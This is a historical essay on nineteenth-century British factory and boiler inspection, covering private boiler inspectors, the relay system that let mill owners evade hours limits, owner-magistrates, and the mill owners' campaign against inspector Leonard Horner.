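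The Act of 1844 required owners to fence machinery but did not cover boilers. After a fatal explosion in Scotland in 1851, Captain Kincaid could only report that it was something "to which the Inspector's authority does not reach". The only official inquiry was the coroner's inquest, which took place only if somebody had died. Juries knew little about engineering and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. Coroners could call an engineer, but nobody was sure who should pay him. In 1869 jurors at an Oxford inquest asked for a scientific investigation, and the coroner said he had no authority to pay for one.

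The courts did little to make owners careful. Until 1846 a coroner's jury could impose a deodand, a kind of fine, on an object that had caused a death. Superintendent Charles Trimmer told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that juries rarely did so, and that one had set a deodand of £10 after a boiler exploded. Injured workers could seldom afford to sue, and those who did usually lost unless they could prove that the employer himself had been negligent.

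### Inspection by owners and insurers

Sir William Fairbairn, a leading Manchester engineer, proposed regular boiler inspections in 1851. At first he thought local or central government might organise them, but by 1853 he wanted manufacturers to do it themselves. His association of steam users, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, opened in January 1855 with 271 members out of the 635 firms and individuals invited. Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler. Trained inspectors examined the boilers, sent each owner a written report and kept a copy.

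Fairbairn wanted to save lives, but he also said openly that the association would remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Lancashire owners had reason to worry about such inspection, since the factory inspectors were already pressing them to fence their machines.

The case for private inspection was reasonable. The association had engineers when the Factory Office had none, and its members paid for its work. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company argued that detailed government rules would hold back improvements in boiler design. Others feared that owners would stop taking care once an official had approved their boilers. People made this objection to almost every new kind of safety inspection, and it applied equally to a private inspector's approval.

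The association only gave advice, and it lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Some owners disliked this, and from 1859 insurance companies offered them inspection and cover together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless. But it was losing business, and in 1864 it began to accept financial liability for the boilers it inspected, in effect insuring them.

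In principle an insurer had good reason to inspect carefully, because it had to pay if it missed a fault. But owners often took out a policy for perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not bother to inspect. These policies covered only the owner's property, and usually only a small part of it, not the workers or passers-by whom an explosion might kill.

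The larger weakness was that owners could refuse inspection. Hiller estimated in 1870 that private bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the national total, which witnesses put at 100,000 to 200,000. The owners who paid for inspection also tended to be the careful ones, so we cannot tell from the good safety record of inspected boilers how much the inspections helped.

The companies could not order even their own clients to shut down a dangerous boiler. The chairman of National Boiler said that his company could only refuse to renew the insurance, and that some boilers it had turned down kept running, in some cases with disastrous results. Many clients would not stop production to let an inspector look inside, so the company had to drop the policy or examine only the outside. Anyone designing a system of private auditors for AI would likewise have to decide whether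 an AI company may decline an audit and what happens when it fails one.

### The government's late response

In 1866 Robert Rawlinson, an engineer sent to investigate a boiler explosion that had brought down a mill, recommended to the Home Office that private bodies inspect every boiler and that owners show the certificates to the factory inspector. This sensible compromise would have kept the private engineers and dealt with the owners who avoided them. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, liked the idea, but nothing came of it. The Home Office and the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, were each trying to pass responsibility for boilers to the other.

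A private member's bill of 1869 would have let the Board of Trade register and inspect boilers. Insurers lobbied MPs against it, and its sponsors withdrew it without a debate. A Commons committee studied the subject in 1870 and 1871. Its chairman sat on the committee of the Manchester association, four of its members were cotton spinners, and it heard from no trade union officials. It rejected compulsory inspection and recommended that owners be legally responsible for explosions and that every explosion be investigated. Bartrip doubts that such a committee could have been objective, and notes that its proposals would have brought the private inspectors more business.

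Parliament finally passed the Boiler Explosions Act in 1882. Its sponsor, Hugh Mason, was a mill owner and president of the Manchester association. The Act required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to hold inquiries, but it did not require preventive inspections.

Deaths were already falling by then. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s, 51 from 1878 to 1881 and 31 from 1882 to 1885. Bartrip suggests possible reasons, including steel boilers, better construction, private inspection and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries, but he cannot separate their effects. He is more confident that private inspection delayed government action and that, although the inspectors were competent, it failed to control explosions because it was voluntary. Both judgements seem right, and the association gave reluctant ministers a respectable reason not to act.

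### Workers, women and scientists on the staff

The engineers and insurers mostly discussed how boilers were built and inspected, while the Trades Union Congress thought misuse was the main cause of explosions. From 1875 it wanted the government to test the people who ran boilers. Union members stood to gain from this, because certified men could expect higher wages, but they were also describing a danger that workers saw every day and an annual inspection could easily miss.

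They similarly argued that the factory inspectorate should have officials with practical experience of the work. This contradicted the inspectors' 1856 claim that people who knew the factory system made the worst deputies. The low-paid under-inspectors of 1893 were probably meant to supply that practical experience.

Women faced more direct opposition. From the 1870s, campaigners in unions and women's organisations called for women inspectors, and blamed the poor inspection of women's work partly on the inspectorate being all male. Redgrave, the chief inspector, replied in 1879 that he doubted "very much whether the office of factory inspector is suitable for women". *The Female Factory Inspectors* (Moring, 2024) quotes him and notes that France appointed women factory inspectors from 1892.

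Britain followed in 1893 with its first women inspectors. One of them, May Abraham, wrote a practical guide to the law on factories, workshops, laundries and docks. It appeared in 1896 and reached a fifth edition in 1905, according to History of OSH's *Reading List*, a bibliography of workplace health and safety. The inspectors had once refused to test recruits on the law, so a guide by one of their newest colleagues must have been useful to them.

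Thomas Legge became the first medical inspector in 1898. *A History of SOM 1935–2010* (Slovak, 2025) describes the certifying surgeons and the medical inspectors as the two groups of doctors that the Factory Acts created. The surgeons were local practitioners who examined one child at a time, while a medical inspector worked for the state and could compare illness across many workplaces. The medical inspector did not need mill families as patients, though like other inspectors he depended on ministers for his post. The inspectorate later added an electrical inspector to deal with the dangers of electricity, which had hardly existed in workplaces in 1833.

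Industrial diseases best show why the inspectorate needed scientists. Lead, arsenic and phosphorus poisoning and anthrax were the first the government officially recognised, and an inspector could not detect them by checking a register or looking for an unfenced shaft. In 1908 G. E. Duckering, who also wrote official reports on workroom dust, published a study of lead poisoning among workers who coated metal goods with a mixture of tin and lead. He repeated the process in a laboratory, built a device to collect the fumes and then sampled the air in real workshops.

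Duckering found that workers took in more lead when they wiped the dipped articles than when they dipped them, though the open bath of molten metal looked more dangerous. The air around the bath was heavily contaminated, but good ventilation reduced the fumes. The respirator he tested, which was packed with glass wool, clogged too quickly to be much use.

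## How did inspectors find out what went on inside the mills?

Inspectors read the mills' records, visited without warning, questioned the people they found there and followed up tips from workers. Owners soon learned to get round the first three methods. Tips were harder to stop, but they depended on workers who could lose their jobs if the owner found out they had written to an inspector.

### Registers

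Inspectors relied heavily on registers, which the *Factories Act 1833* let them order owners to keep. According to Cawood, when Horner took over Lancashire in 1836, he published model registers and time books in the *London Gazette* and the local newspapers and sent a circular to every manufacturer.

From 1844 every mill also had to post a notice where people could easily read it. According to Hutchins and Harrison, the required details included starting, finishing and meal times, any lost time the mill was making up, and the names and addresses of the inspector and sub-inspector. Workers who could read could check the mill's actual hours against the notice, and knew where to write if they didn't match.

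Mill owners or their managers filled in the registers, so an owner who worked children for thirteen hours could write down the legal number of hours instead. Inspectors could catch careless owners from the registers alone, but they needed other evidence to compare the registers with when an owner lied.

Paperwork also took time that inspectors could have spent in the mills. In August 1838 the House of Commons ordered figures on the workers and engine power in every factory. Horner reported the following January that sorting the answers had already occupied one man full-time for more than a month and would take nearly as long again.

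The Act of 1833 included a rule meant to make overwork easier to prove. If a child stayed inside the mill's outer walls for more than nine hours in a day, the owner was liable even if nobody had seen the child working. But the rule did not cover schoolrooms, open playgrounds or waiting rooms without machinery, and an inspector still had to show when the child had arrived.

### Visits

An inspector could walk into a working mill at any hour, but he could seldom arrive unexpectedly. Horner admitted in the same report that "our being in the neighbourhood is speedily known", and that guilty owners then did all they could to escape detection.

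On 23 November 1838, at a mill near Bury, Horner noticed a girl who looked too young for the twelve-hour day she was working. Her certificate, dated August 1836, gave her age as thirteen, but her father, a spinner who employed her as his piecer, admitted that she was still only eleven or twelve. She had worked these hours for more than two years, and Horner thought earlier visits had missed her because she was probably absent or in hiding. He believed that the owner, whom he had heard described as most benevolent, knew nothing about it. The mill's papers were in order, so Horner discovered the violation only by looking at the girl and questioning her father.

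The law made surprise visits harder. Under the 1833 Act, anyone complaining of an offence had to do so by the inspector's next "duly notified" visit, which implies that inspectors were expected to announce at least some visits. The complainant also had to give the accused written notice within fourteen days of the offence. In 1844 Parliament extended the time for complaints to two months.

The more important change in 1844 let deputies enter the workrooms for the first time, day or night, whenever anyone was working there. Section 3 of the *Factories Act 1844* also let them enter, by day, any place they had reason to believe was a factory, which helped with owners who had not registered. Anyone who knowingly delayed them at the door, or tried to hide a child from them, was guilty of obstruction.

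Both ranks could bring a constable, but policemen's local loyalties made this less useful. As late as 1858 Horner complained to the Home Office of the "great difficulty in finding a trustworthy constable", meaning one whom the owners did not influence.

### Questioning workers

Workers could tell inspectors what no register would show. An inspector's letter of 1836, reproduced in The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act*, describes what boys at the firm of Taylor, Ibbotson & Co. told him. They had started at six on a Friday morning and worked until four on Saturday afternoon, thirty-four hours later, stopping only for meals and an extra hour at midnight. The inspector could hardly believe it, so he put the same questions to every boy, and they all gave the same answers. After that he looked at the time book with one of the masters present. Questioning the boys first was sensible, because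 the master had no chance to learn what they had said and prepare an explanation.

Adults had more reason to keep quiet. Martin writes that magistrates ignored "blatant intimidation" of witnesses who depended on the accused for their living. Owners could also pressure a whole workforce. During the slump of 1847, manufacturers campaigned to stop the ten-hour limit from coming fully into force, and workers signed petitions against the limit. When officials questioned them, the signatories said that their employers had threatened to dismiss them unless they signed. Horner had 10,270 men asked their opinion, and about 70 per cent wanted a ten-hour day even if it meant lower wages.

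The 1844 Act gave witnesses some protection. Inspectors and sub-inspectors could now question a worker alone and require him to sign a declaration that his answers were true. They could also question anyone who had worked at the mill within the previous two months. A person who had left had less to fear from the owner, although another mill might still refuse to hire a known informer. A private interview was also of limited use if the worker later had to repeat his story in court in front of his employer.

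### Meeting the workers' committees

In November 1844 the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, warned inspectors not to communicate with the Short-Time Committees, because it would have "an injurious effect on the public service". Horner still met their local representatives on his tours and encouraged his sub-inspectors to listen to them.

Graham's advice had some merit, because the committees were campaigning to change the law and an official who met them gave owners an excuse to call him partisan. But Horner breakfasted with manufacturers, so refusing to see their workers would have made him look partisan too. He also had a practical reason to see workers, who were in the mill every day, whereas an inspector might come once a year. Cawood finds that they were far more willing than owners to support him.

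### The mill at Earby

Cawood says that many of Horner's most spectacular prosecutions began with information from workers. His example is the prosecution of Christopher Bracewell & Brothers, who had a mill at Earby, which he dates to 1849. Spartacus Educational reprints Horner's own account of the case.

On 4 May, Horner and a sub-inspector, Jones, went to the mill, which stood by itself in an open field outside the village. As they approached, they saw one of the Bracewell brothers running from the house to the mill. This looked suspicious, but they searched and found nothing wrong.

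A few days later Horner received an anonymous letter. The writer said that when Bracewell saw the inspector coming, he had gone to the mill and put the under-age children into the privies. The writer also said that the children worked thirteen or fourteen hours a day.

Jones went back a few days later, this time with the superintendent of police from Colne. He made his usual examination, then told the policeman to search the privies. They found thirteen children inside, all illegally employed.

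Jones relied on the right of entry that deputies had gained in 1844. The letter mattered even more, because Horner had already failed to find the children even though he could enter every room in the building. Since the writer gave no name, we cannot tell whether Horner's contact with the committees helped prompt the letter. Workers' belief that he would act may have been enough.

The search also left half of the letter untested. Finding thirteen children in a privy was good evidence that the mill was employing children illegally, but it did not show whether anyone had worked for fourteen hours. Somebody would have had to account for a worker's whole day to establish that.

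### Why inspectors could not check relays

The Act of 1847 cut the working day of women and young persons to ten hours, but let mills place those hours anywhere in the fifteen hours between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. The law did not limit men's hours. An owner could therefore run his machines for longer than ten hours by keeping his men at work and bringing in relays of women and young persons to help them.

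Many mills had used relays with children in the 1830s. Howell described the version that followed the 1847 Act as "shuffling the hands about in endless variety", so that no complete set of workers was ever in one room. In 1849 Horner counted 114 mills in his district working this way. Most ran from 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m. with an hour and a half for meals, and some ran for the full fifteen hours.

The following timetable is invented but uses those common hours. The mill stops for breakfast from 8 to 8.30 and for dinner from 12.30 to 1.30, so its machines run for twelve hours. The owner divides his women and young persons into six groups and gives each a different two hours off.

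| Group | Off work | At work | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.00–8.00 a.m. | 8.30–12.30, 1.30–7.30 | 10 |
| B | 8.30–10.30 a.m. | 6.00–8.00, 10.30–12.30, 1.30–7.30 | 10 |
| C | 10.30 a.m.–12.30 p.m. | 6.00–8.00, 8.30–10.30, 1.30–7.30 | 10 |
| D | 1.30–3.30 p.m. | 6.00–8.00, 8.30–12.30, 3.30–7.30 | 10 |
| E | 3.30–5.30 p.m. | 6.00–8.00, 8.30–12.30, 1.30–3.30, 5.30–7.30 | 10 |
| F | 5.30–7.30 p.m. | 6.00–8.00, 8.30–12.30, 1.30–5.30 | 10 |

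Under the written schedule, nobody works more than ten hours. But if the owner keeps group C at work through its break, its members work for twelve. An inspector who arrives at 9 a.m. or 4 p.m. sees them at their machines when they are supposed to be there. If he comes at 11 a.m., the owner can say that these women belong to group D and will have their break after dinner. To prove otherwise, the inspector would have to recognise the same women and keep track of them from six in the morning until half past seven at night. The mill might employ hundreds of people, and the owner could change the groups the next day.

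A single visit therefore proved nothing about hours, because some lawful timetable would have put a woman at her machine when the inspector walked in, however long she had really worked. A mill manager in Manchester told Horner that under a law allowing relays, "if there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all". An owner with more than a thousand workers said he could cheat Horner even if Horner lived in the mill.

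The relay system was hard on workers even when owners obeyed the ten-hour limit. In March 1849 an unnamed correspondent told Lord Ashley about a factory in Stalybridge that had 335 women and young persons on relays and sent them out at odd times in all weathers. Some lived two miles away, so they could do little with an hour off except wander the streets.

### The dispute over section 26

The inspectors thought Parliament had already banned relays. Section 26 of the 1844 Act said that everyone's hours counted from when the first child or young person started work in the morning. On the inspectors' reading, if one girl in the invented mill began at six, the working day of every woman and young person there also began at six. Ten hours of work and an hour and a half of meals would end at 5.30 p.m., and any of them found working after that would be working illegally. This reading would have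 made overwork easy to detect. Graham, whose government had passed the Act, endorsed the reading in a letter to the inspectors in 1845.

Some employers decided the wording was loose enough to ignore. A few mills brought back relays in 1847, even though trade was poor, and the courts could not agree on whether relays were legal. Ashley told the Commons that magistrates in Bradford took one view and those in Manchester another (Hansard, March 1850). The government's lawyers sided with the inspectors, but many magistrates still refused to convict.

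Employers sent the new Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, a flood of petitions. On 5 August 1848 he advised inspectors not to prosecute owners for using relays, or for breaking "the letter of the Act", unless they had reason to believe that the young persons had worked longer than the law allowed. (Cawood dates the letter to August 1849, but he also cites Factory Office minutes of 10 August 1848 on the inspectors' suspicions of Grey, so the earlier date is probably right.)

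Relays made the evidence Grey was asking for almost impossible to get. Horner replied that they violated the "spirit and scope" of the law as well as its letter, and asked directly whether he was to stop interfering with owners who used them. Grey backed down and said he did not intend to interfere with the inspectors' discretion.

Horner, Howell and Saunders kept prosecuting. Magistrates generally supported Howell and Saunders, who worked in the south and east of England, but often did not support Horner. After one case had failed three times, he reported that he could no longer stop any mill in that magistrate's division from using relays. Stuart refused to join his colleagues, arguing that strict enforcement would be harsher than Parliament had intended. Marx writes in *Capital* (reproduced by Bibliomania) that Stuart allowed relays throughout Scotland, where they soon flourished again.

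Law-abiding owners in Lancashire were also angry with Horner, because they thought he was tolerating relays. They could not compete with neighbours who ran their machines for longer.

Trade recovered in 1849 and relays spread quickly. Horner took a test case, *Ryder v. Mills*, to the Court of Exchequer, a higher court, which ruled against him early in 1850. Baron Parke said the court strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to prohibit relays, but could not punish a man on that suspicion, because the Act did not contain "words indicating plainly and clearly" that relays were an offence. Requiring plain words is fair when a law imposes penalties, but it meant that only Parliament could solve the problem.

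### Fixing the working day

On 14 March 1850 Ashley asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill to restore what he said Parliament had intended in 1844. He first planned to reword section 26, but a group of lawyers concluded that no single clause would work without new rules on meal times.

The government proposed a simpler rule, a fixed working day for women and young persons from 6 to 6 or from 7 to 7, with an hour and a half for meals and a 2 p.m. finish on Saturdays. Grey, who had told inspectors not to insist on the letter of the Act, now said he did not think anyone could enforce a limit on hours while the fifteen-hour span remained. Robert Saunders had reached the same conclusion in his report for 1849, writing that only a uniform set of hours for each protected class in a mill could prevent overwork.

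The change made the inspector's work far easier. Before 1850 he had to prove how long a woman had been working. Afterwards, if a mill had chosen the earlier hours and he found a woman at a machine at a quarter past six in the evening, he had seen the offence himself. A mill could still cheat by cutting into meal times, but it could gain at most the hour and a half set aside for them. The old span had left room, after meals, for three and a half hours of work beyond the legal ten.

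In exchange, workers could be made to work ten and a half hours on weekdays, and two hours more a week than under the 1847 Act. Delegates of the Short-Time Committees debated the offer at the Cotton Tree Tavern in Manchester on 12 May 1850. They resolved to press for ten hours within the new limits but not to endanger the bill if they failed, and they reserved the right to ask Parliament again later. Richard Oastler and others thought Ashley a traitor for accepting the offer. The delegates were probably right, since the ten-hour limit was unenforceable and had not given many workers a ten-hour day.

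The 1844 Act did not say when in the day the working hours had to fall, which R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a factory inspector quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*, later called its "fatal defect". Parliament repeated the defect for children in 1850, when the new law left their hours within the old fifteen-hour span. That year the inspectors found 257 mills using 3,742 children to help the men after the women and young persons had gone home. Ashley had twice tried to include children in the 1850 Act. He lost the first vote by thirty and the second by one, because opponents suspected he really wanted to shorten the hours of the men, who could not work without helpers.

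Many workers did want that, and a large meeting at Todmorden in January 1850 went further, calling for a legal limit on the hours a mill could run its engine. This would have been even easier to check than a fixed working day, because an inspector would have needed to know only whether the machinery was moving, not anyone's age or hours. But it would also have limited men's hours, and Parliament would not go that far. Instead, Palmerston, Home Secretary from 1853, asked Horner to draft an Act that put children on fixed hours too. Martin credits the Act with finally ending the relay system.

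Later court records show that charges had become much simpler. A list of prosecutions from 1862, reproduced by The National Archives, includes Mary Jones, who had a factory near Bridgend in Wales. Her offence was "employing three young persons after 6 p.m." Others on the list had employed young persons after two o'clock on a Saturday. None of these charges required anyone to count a worker's hours.

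Inspectors still struggled to enforce limits on hours in trades where the law set a maximum but let employers choose when the hours were worked. Hansard records that in March 1900 the MP Trevelyan asked the Home Secretary to reprint the inspectors' reports on relays from 1838 to 1850, along with recent reports on the difficulty of enforcing limits on hours in laundries and workshops.

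## How did mill owners resist inspection?

When an inspector found a child working illegally, he had to persuade a court to punish the owner. In Lancashire in the 1830s, the magistrate hearing the case was often a mill owner himself. Owners also lobbied Parliament to weaken the law, published arguments against it and, in 1855, asked the Home Secretary to dismiss the inspector Leonard Horner.

### Mill owners as magistrates

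Horner described the Lancashire courts in a May 1837 letter to the economist Nassau Senior, who printed it in *Letters on the Factory Act* the same year. One mill owner had sat alone to try his own sons, who rented his mill. Another had decided a case against his brother. Several times, owners had tried other owners from the same town. All of them gave the lowest penalty they could, sometimes for a second or third offence.

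Horner reported in October 1836 that magistrates who owned mills must often favour the accused without realising it, and that people would doubt the motives of even a fair magistrate who was lenient. He and the other inspectors asked Parliament to restore the ban on mill owners hearing factory cases, which the Act of 1833 had dropped.

Senior objected that almost every businessman in the cotton towns had some connection with a factory. If Parliament barred them all from trying factory cases, clergymen and country gentlemen would try them instead, and they generally disliked mill owners and knew little about mills. This was a reasonable objection to a very wide ban, but it hardly justified letting a father hear a case against his own sons.

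In 1840 a Commons committee publicly criticised the Lancashire magistrates and recommended banning mill owners from hearing factory cases. The Act of 1844 barred anyone who occupied a factory, along with his father, sons and brothers, from hearing them. According to Hutchins and Harrison, the Act also required two magistrates to hear a case instead of one, and raised the fines.

An owner's friends and customers could still try him. Cawood quotes Horner's complaint in 1849 that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. Some magistrates may honestly have been unsure of the law, since the courts had not yet settled whether relays were legal.

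### The Ashworth cases

The Ashworths of Bolton were known as good employers, so prosecuting them let Horner show that he would make no exceptions. Four magistrates heard the case on 12 June 1837. Cawood finds that the owners sat beside the magistrates in court and made a public statement after the verdict. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted the firm on three others. They imposed the minimum fine, 60 shillings in all, with 51 shillings in costs.

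Edmund Ashworth, one of the partners, had given his side in a letter to Senior a week earlier. He wrote that the certifying surgeon lived two and a half miles away, so the surgeon and the firm had agreed that he would come every few weeks to examine all the new children together. John Heathcote, one of Horner's superintendents, visited between two of these examinations and found four children without certificates, one of whom had worked for only two and a half days. The firm's clerks did not enter children in the registers until the surgeon had passed them, so each child also lacked a school certificate and two registers were incomplete. Heathcote drew up ten charges from these findings.

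If Ashworth's account is accurate, the firm had some reason to feel wronged, because the surgeon had promised that nobody would take advantage of the arrangement. But the arrangement also allowed the firm to work a child for weeks before anyone checked the child's age. A few days before the visit, Ashworth had told Senior that the firm regularly employed children without school certificates because its machines would otherwise stand idle.

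Horner prosecuted the firm again in May 1840, for illegally employing a child under thirteen, and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that Horner had proved his case but acquitted the firm because they found it had not been wilfully or grossly negligent. They fined the child's father 20 shillings with costs. The 1833 Act allowed courts to excuse owners on this ground, but the magistrates had punished a parent for an arrangement that the firm had also profited from and could have prevented by checking its own records. Other magistrates read the law differently. In 1843, those at Bury fined a firm 20 shillings because they held owners responsible for what their overlookers did.

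Such small fines gave owners little reason to obey. In Rochdale people called the usual fine the "sovereign remedy", after the gold coin worth £1. The Ashworths paid £5 11s., including costs, for a conviction in 1837. Edmund Ashworth estimated that complying with the Act cost the firm nearly £200 a year, about as much as 36 such convictions. Inspectors and superintendents visited few mills more than once or twice a year, so an owner who thought only about money would have done better to ignore the law and pay when caught.

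Horner thought that for many owners, appearing in court was the worst part of the punishment. He suggested that Parliament consider letting inspectors impose small fines for minor offences without a hearing, unless the owner asked for one. This would have spared careless owners public disgrace and kept the courts for serious cases. But it would not have helped with the serious cases, where owners had most to gain from friendly magistrates.

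### The bill of 1836

The limit on children's hours was due to cover twelve-year-olds from 1836. That spring Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, introduced a bill to lower the age limit from thirteen back to twelve, which would have let twelve-year-olds go on working a twelve-hour day. Cawood says Thomson acted under pressure from manufacturers. *The Times* attacked the bill for leaving children "free to perish, if it suits their fancy".

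The bill passed its second reading (the Commons' vote on its general principle) on 9 May by only two votes. Some in the press claimed that mill owners had bribed MPs, but Cawood cites no proof. Thomson decided the majority was too small and dropped the bill. The government announced it would keep enforcing the 1833 Act, and Lord John Russell, the Home Secretary, began consulting the inspectors about changes to the law.

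Cawood treats this as a sign that Parliament supported the inspectors. That seems too generous, because a majority of MPs had just voted to remove an entire year group of children from the Act's main protection. Owners could also influence the law less openly. Martin writes that Parliament often deliberately added loopholes to factory bills under pressure from interested parties.

### Senior's last hour

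In the spring of 1837 Senior toured the cotton district, talked to leading manufacturers and sent Thomson three letters. In the first he argued that a mill made its whole profit in the last hour of the day, and that a ten-hour limit would therefore ruin the industry.

Senior imagined an owner who had invested £100,000, with £80,000 in his building and machines and £20,000 in raw materials and wages. The mill made goods worth £115,000 a year. It ran for an average of eleven and a half hours a day, or twenty-three half-hours, so Senior attributed £5,000 of the year's goods to each half-hour.

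| Part of the day | Value of goods over a year | What it paid for, according to Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 half-hours | £100,000 | Replacing the capital |
| 21st half-hour | £5,000 | Wear and ageing of the mill and machines |
| Last 2 half-hours | £10,000 | Net profit of 10 per cent |

If the mill closed an hour earlier and prices stayed the same, it would produce £10,000 less in goods and so lose all its profit. If it closed an hour and a half earlier, it could not even afford to replace worn-out machines.

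DeLong (1986), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, points out that Senior overlooked how a mill working shorter hours also spends less, because it needs less working capital, the money tied up in materials and wages. We can correct the sum with Senior's own figures. He wrote that the £20,000 of working capital turned over in rather more than two months. Five turnovers a year come to £100,000, which is probably what the first twenty half-hours paid for.

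If the mill closes an hour earlier, its output falls to £105,000. If spending on materials and wages falls in proportion, that spending drops to about £91,300. After £5,000 for wear, the owner still has a profit of about £8,700. Even if wages make up half of the spending and he pays his workers as much as before, his profit is about £4,300. This would be a painful cut, and owners had good reason to oppose it, but it would not destroy the industry. Senior added £2,600 for the extra working capital a longer day would need, but he did not make the opposite adjustment for a shorter day.

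Horner missed this mistake. He doubted the profit rate of 10 per cent, because many men had started with borrowed money and become very rich within a few years. He warned that when manufacturers discussed their profits, "their object always is to show for how little they work". But even Horner, the strictest inspector, accepted the industry's main economic claim and agreed with Senior that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences", perhaps because he had no independent figures to check it.

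Hutchins and Harrison describe better evidence from an 1843 report by J. L. Kennedy, who investigated calico printing for a royal commission. One works ran its printing machines fifteen hours a day for four months, during which output fell by a tenth and the share of spoiled cloth doubled. Spoilage returned to its former level when the owners shortened the day. Kennedy concluded that in skilled work "the loss, rather than the profit, begins in the last hour". This shows that Senior was wrong to assume that tired workers produced as much as fresh ones. It does not prove that a ten-hour day would be profitable, because fifteen hours is much longer than the day he had considered.

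Milner Gibson, an MP, still used Senior's calculation in the Commons in 1844 to oppose a ten-hour day. Newspapers criticised it within days, and the *Spectator* argued that two more hours of leisure a day for cotton workers would be worth it even if cloth became a sixth more expensive.

The later Acts tested Senior's prediction. From 1853 women, young persons and children could work at most sixty hours a week, an average of ten a day, and few mills could run for long without them. By Senior's calculation, this should have wiped out both the profit and the money for repairs. DeLong notes that the industry did not go bankrupt, though faster machines and growing trade may have helped.

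### The owners' better arguments

Some of the owners' other complaints were stronger. Idle machinery did cost money, as Horner accepted. One of the Ashworths told Senior that a labourer who put down his spade left eighteen pence of capital idle, while a worker who left the mill left £100 idle. Britain exported about three-quarters of its cotton goods, and foreign mills usually ran for thirteen hours a day or more. The leading fine spinners estimated that a ten-hour day would raise their prices by 16 per cent. Parliament was regulating only textile mills, although children in some other trades worked longer hours in worse conditions.

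Owners also disliked the rules. They told Senior that the inspectors suddenly issued detailed regulations and withdrew them just as people began to understand them. They said a court could fine an owner for overworking a child who stayed in the mill five minutes to tie a shoe, or for keeping a false register if one child in eighty came half an hour late. They were willing to limit children's hours but wanted penalties only for real violations. They were also tired of going to London every year to oppose another bill.

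Horner replied that the inspectors sent every rule to every mill free of charge and advertised it twice in the county newspaper. He admitted that some of the early rules had proved unnecessary and others "unreasonably troublesome", and said the inspectors had replaced them in October 1836. So the owners had been at least partly right. Horner also said he would welcome government control over the rules, which Parliament introduced in 1844.

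Horner conceded much less about trivial prosecutions, and challenged the owners to name a single case. He said the children who had stayed too long were cleaning machines while the adults ate dinner. The owner with the false register was working eighty children for twelve hours and recording eight. Horner argued that if the law punished only real violations, owners would stop keeping the records that inspectors needed to discover them. Edmund Ashworth admitted that he knew of no conviction for a purely formal offence. His own summons arrived soon afterwards, and it was closer to a purely formal case than one would expect from Horner's letter. Horner was right that inspectors needed the records, but he could have imposed smaller fines for mistakes in them and still required owners to keep them.

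The owners objected most strongly to letting superintendents into the workrooms. They said a mill depended on discipline as much as a regiment or a ship did, and could not run if officials walked about inviting workers to complain. One owner told Senior that he was preparing to move to the Tyrol if their right of entry became law. Horner answered that distillers, soap-boilers and paper-makers already had to admit tax officers, and that protecting children was at least as good a reason. Two of the owners said they would object much less if the inspector chose his own superintendents and answered for their conduct. The condition was sensible, given what men like Trimmer and Webster did in the job. Parliament gave the inspectors' deputies the right of entry in 1844 but left the Home Secretary to appoint them.

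### Fencing the overhead shafts

The largest organised campaign against inspection began with a dispute about safety. Mills carried power from the engine to the machines through rotating shafts, many of them near the ceiling. A shaft could catch a worker's clothes and pull him in. The 1844 Act required owners to fence every shaft, but they argued that nobody needed protection from one more than seven feet above the floor.

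This sounded reasonable, and for nine years the inspectors did not fully enforce the rule. But workers had to climb to whitewash the ceilings and oil the shafts, and Hutchins and Harrison describe repeated accidents during this work. Lord Palmerston, then Home Secretary, told the inspectors that their failure to enforce the law had caused many of the accidents.

In January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would require fencing on every shaft, however high. Two months later a deputation of owners persuaded Palmerston to suspend the order. The inspectors replaced it with a vaguer one that let owners choose how to make high shafts safe. Many owners did nothing, and accidents did not fall. A third order, in January 1855, again required secure fencing on all horizontal shafts. It specified a fixed casing for those below seven feet but did not define secure fencing above that height. Owners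 could fairly complain that they had received three sets of instructions in a year, although their own lobbying had caused much of the confusion.

### The campaign against Horner

In March 1855 Lancashire mill owners formed the Factory Law Amendment Association. Its president was Henry Ashworth, whose firm Horner had prosecuted twice. Members paid a shilling for each horsepower of their machinery, so the largest mills contributed most. In April the local associations merged into the National Association of Factory Occupiers.

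The association's rules barred it from trying to abolish inspection or change the legal hours of women and children. Its stated aims were to prevent further restrictions, amend the law and protect members from improper prosecutions. Hutchins and Harrison think it really wanted to repeal the Factory Acts. The president of the Manchester Chamber of Commerce told the association's founding meeting that Parliament should never have passed such laws, and a speaker at Halifax complained that inspectors treated owners like "the greatest scum of the earth". These speeches show that some members wanted repeal, but the association may have left repeal out of its rules because other members did not want it.

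Most of the owners Senior met in 1837 had agreed that Horner did a difficult job "mildly and judiciously". At the association's first meeting, speakers called his prosecutions disgraceful and hoped that this "very old man" would soon retire. The *Manchester Guardian* encouraged owners to demand his dismissal, while *The Times* had long supported the inspectors and printed extracts from their reports.

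The association also arranged to publish a pamphlet by Harriet Martineau, a well-known writer on economics, called *The Factory Controversy: A Warning against Meddling Legislation*. Charles Dickens took the other side in his magazine *Household Words*, where he repeatedly called the owners' group the "Association for the Mangling of Operatives". The joke was effective because it drew attention to injured workers and away from the owners' complaints about officials.

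In November 1855 the association petitioned Sir George Grey, who was Home Secretary again, to remove Horner. Grey refused, although in June he had reprimanded Horner for provoking the owners and told him to moderate his reports. Cawood finds no clear explanation for the refusal but suggests that Palmerston, by then Prime Minister, helped to protect Horner. As Home Secretary, Palmerston had taken a personal interest in factory workers, and Horner had always answered his questions promptly and thoroughly.

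Cawood thinks the refusal established that outside lobbying could not get a civil servant dismissed. But his comparison with Edwin Chadwick suggests that Horner was also lucky. Hostile engineers and doctors had got Chadwick removed from the General Board of Health a year earlier, and Cawood suspects that Horner might have lost his post too if Russell had been Prime Minister. A less friendly minister could still legally have dismissed Horner.

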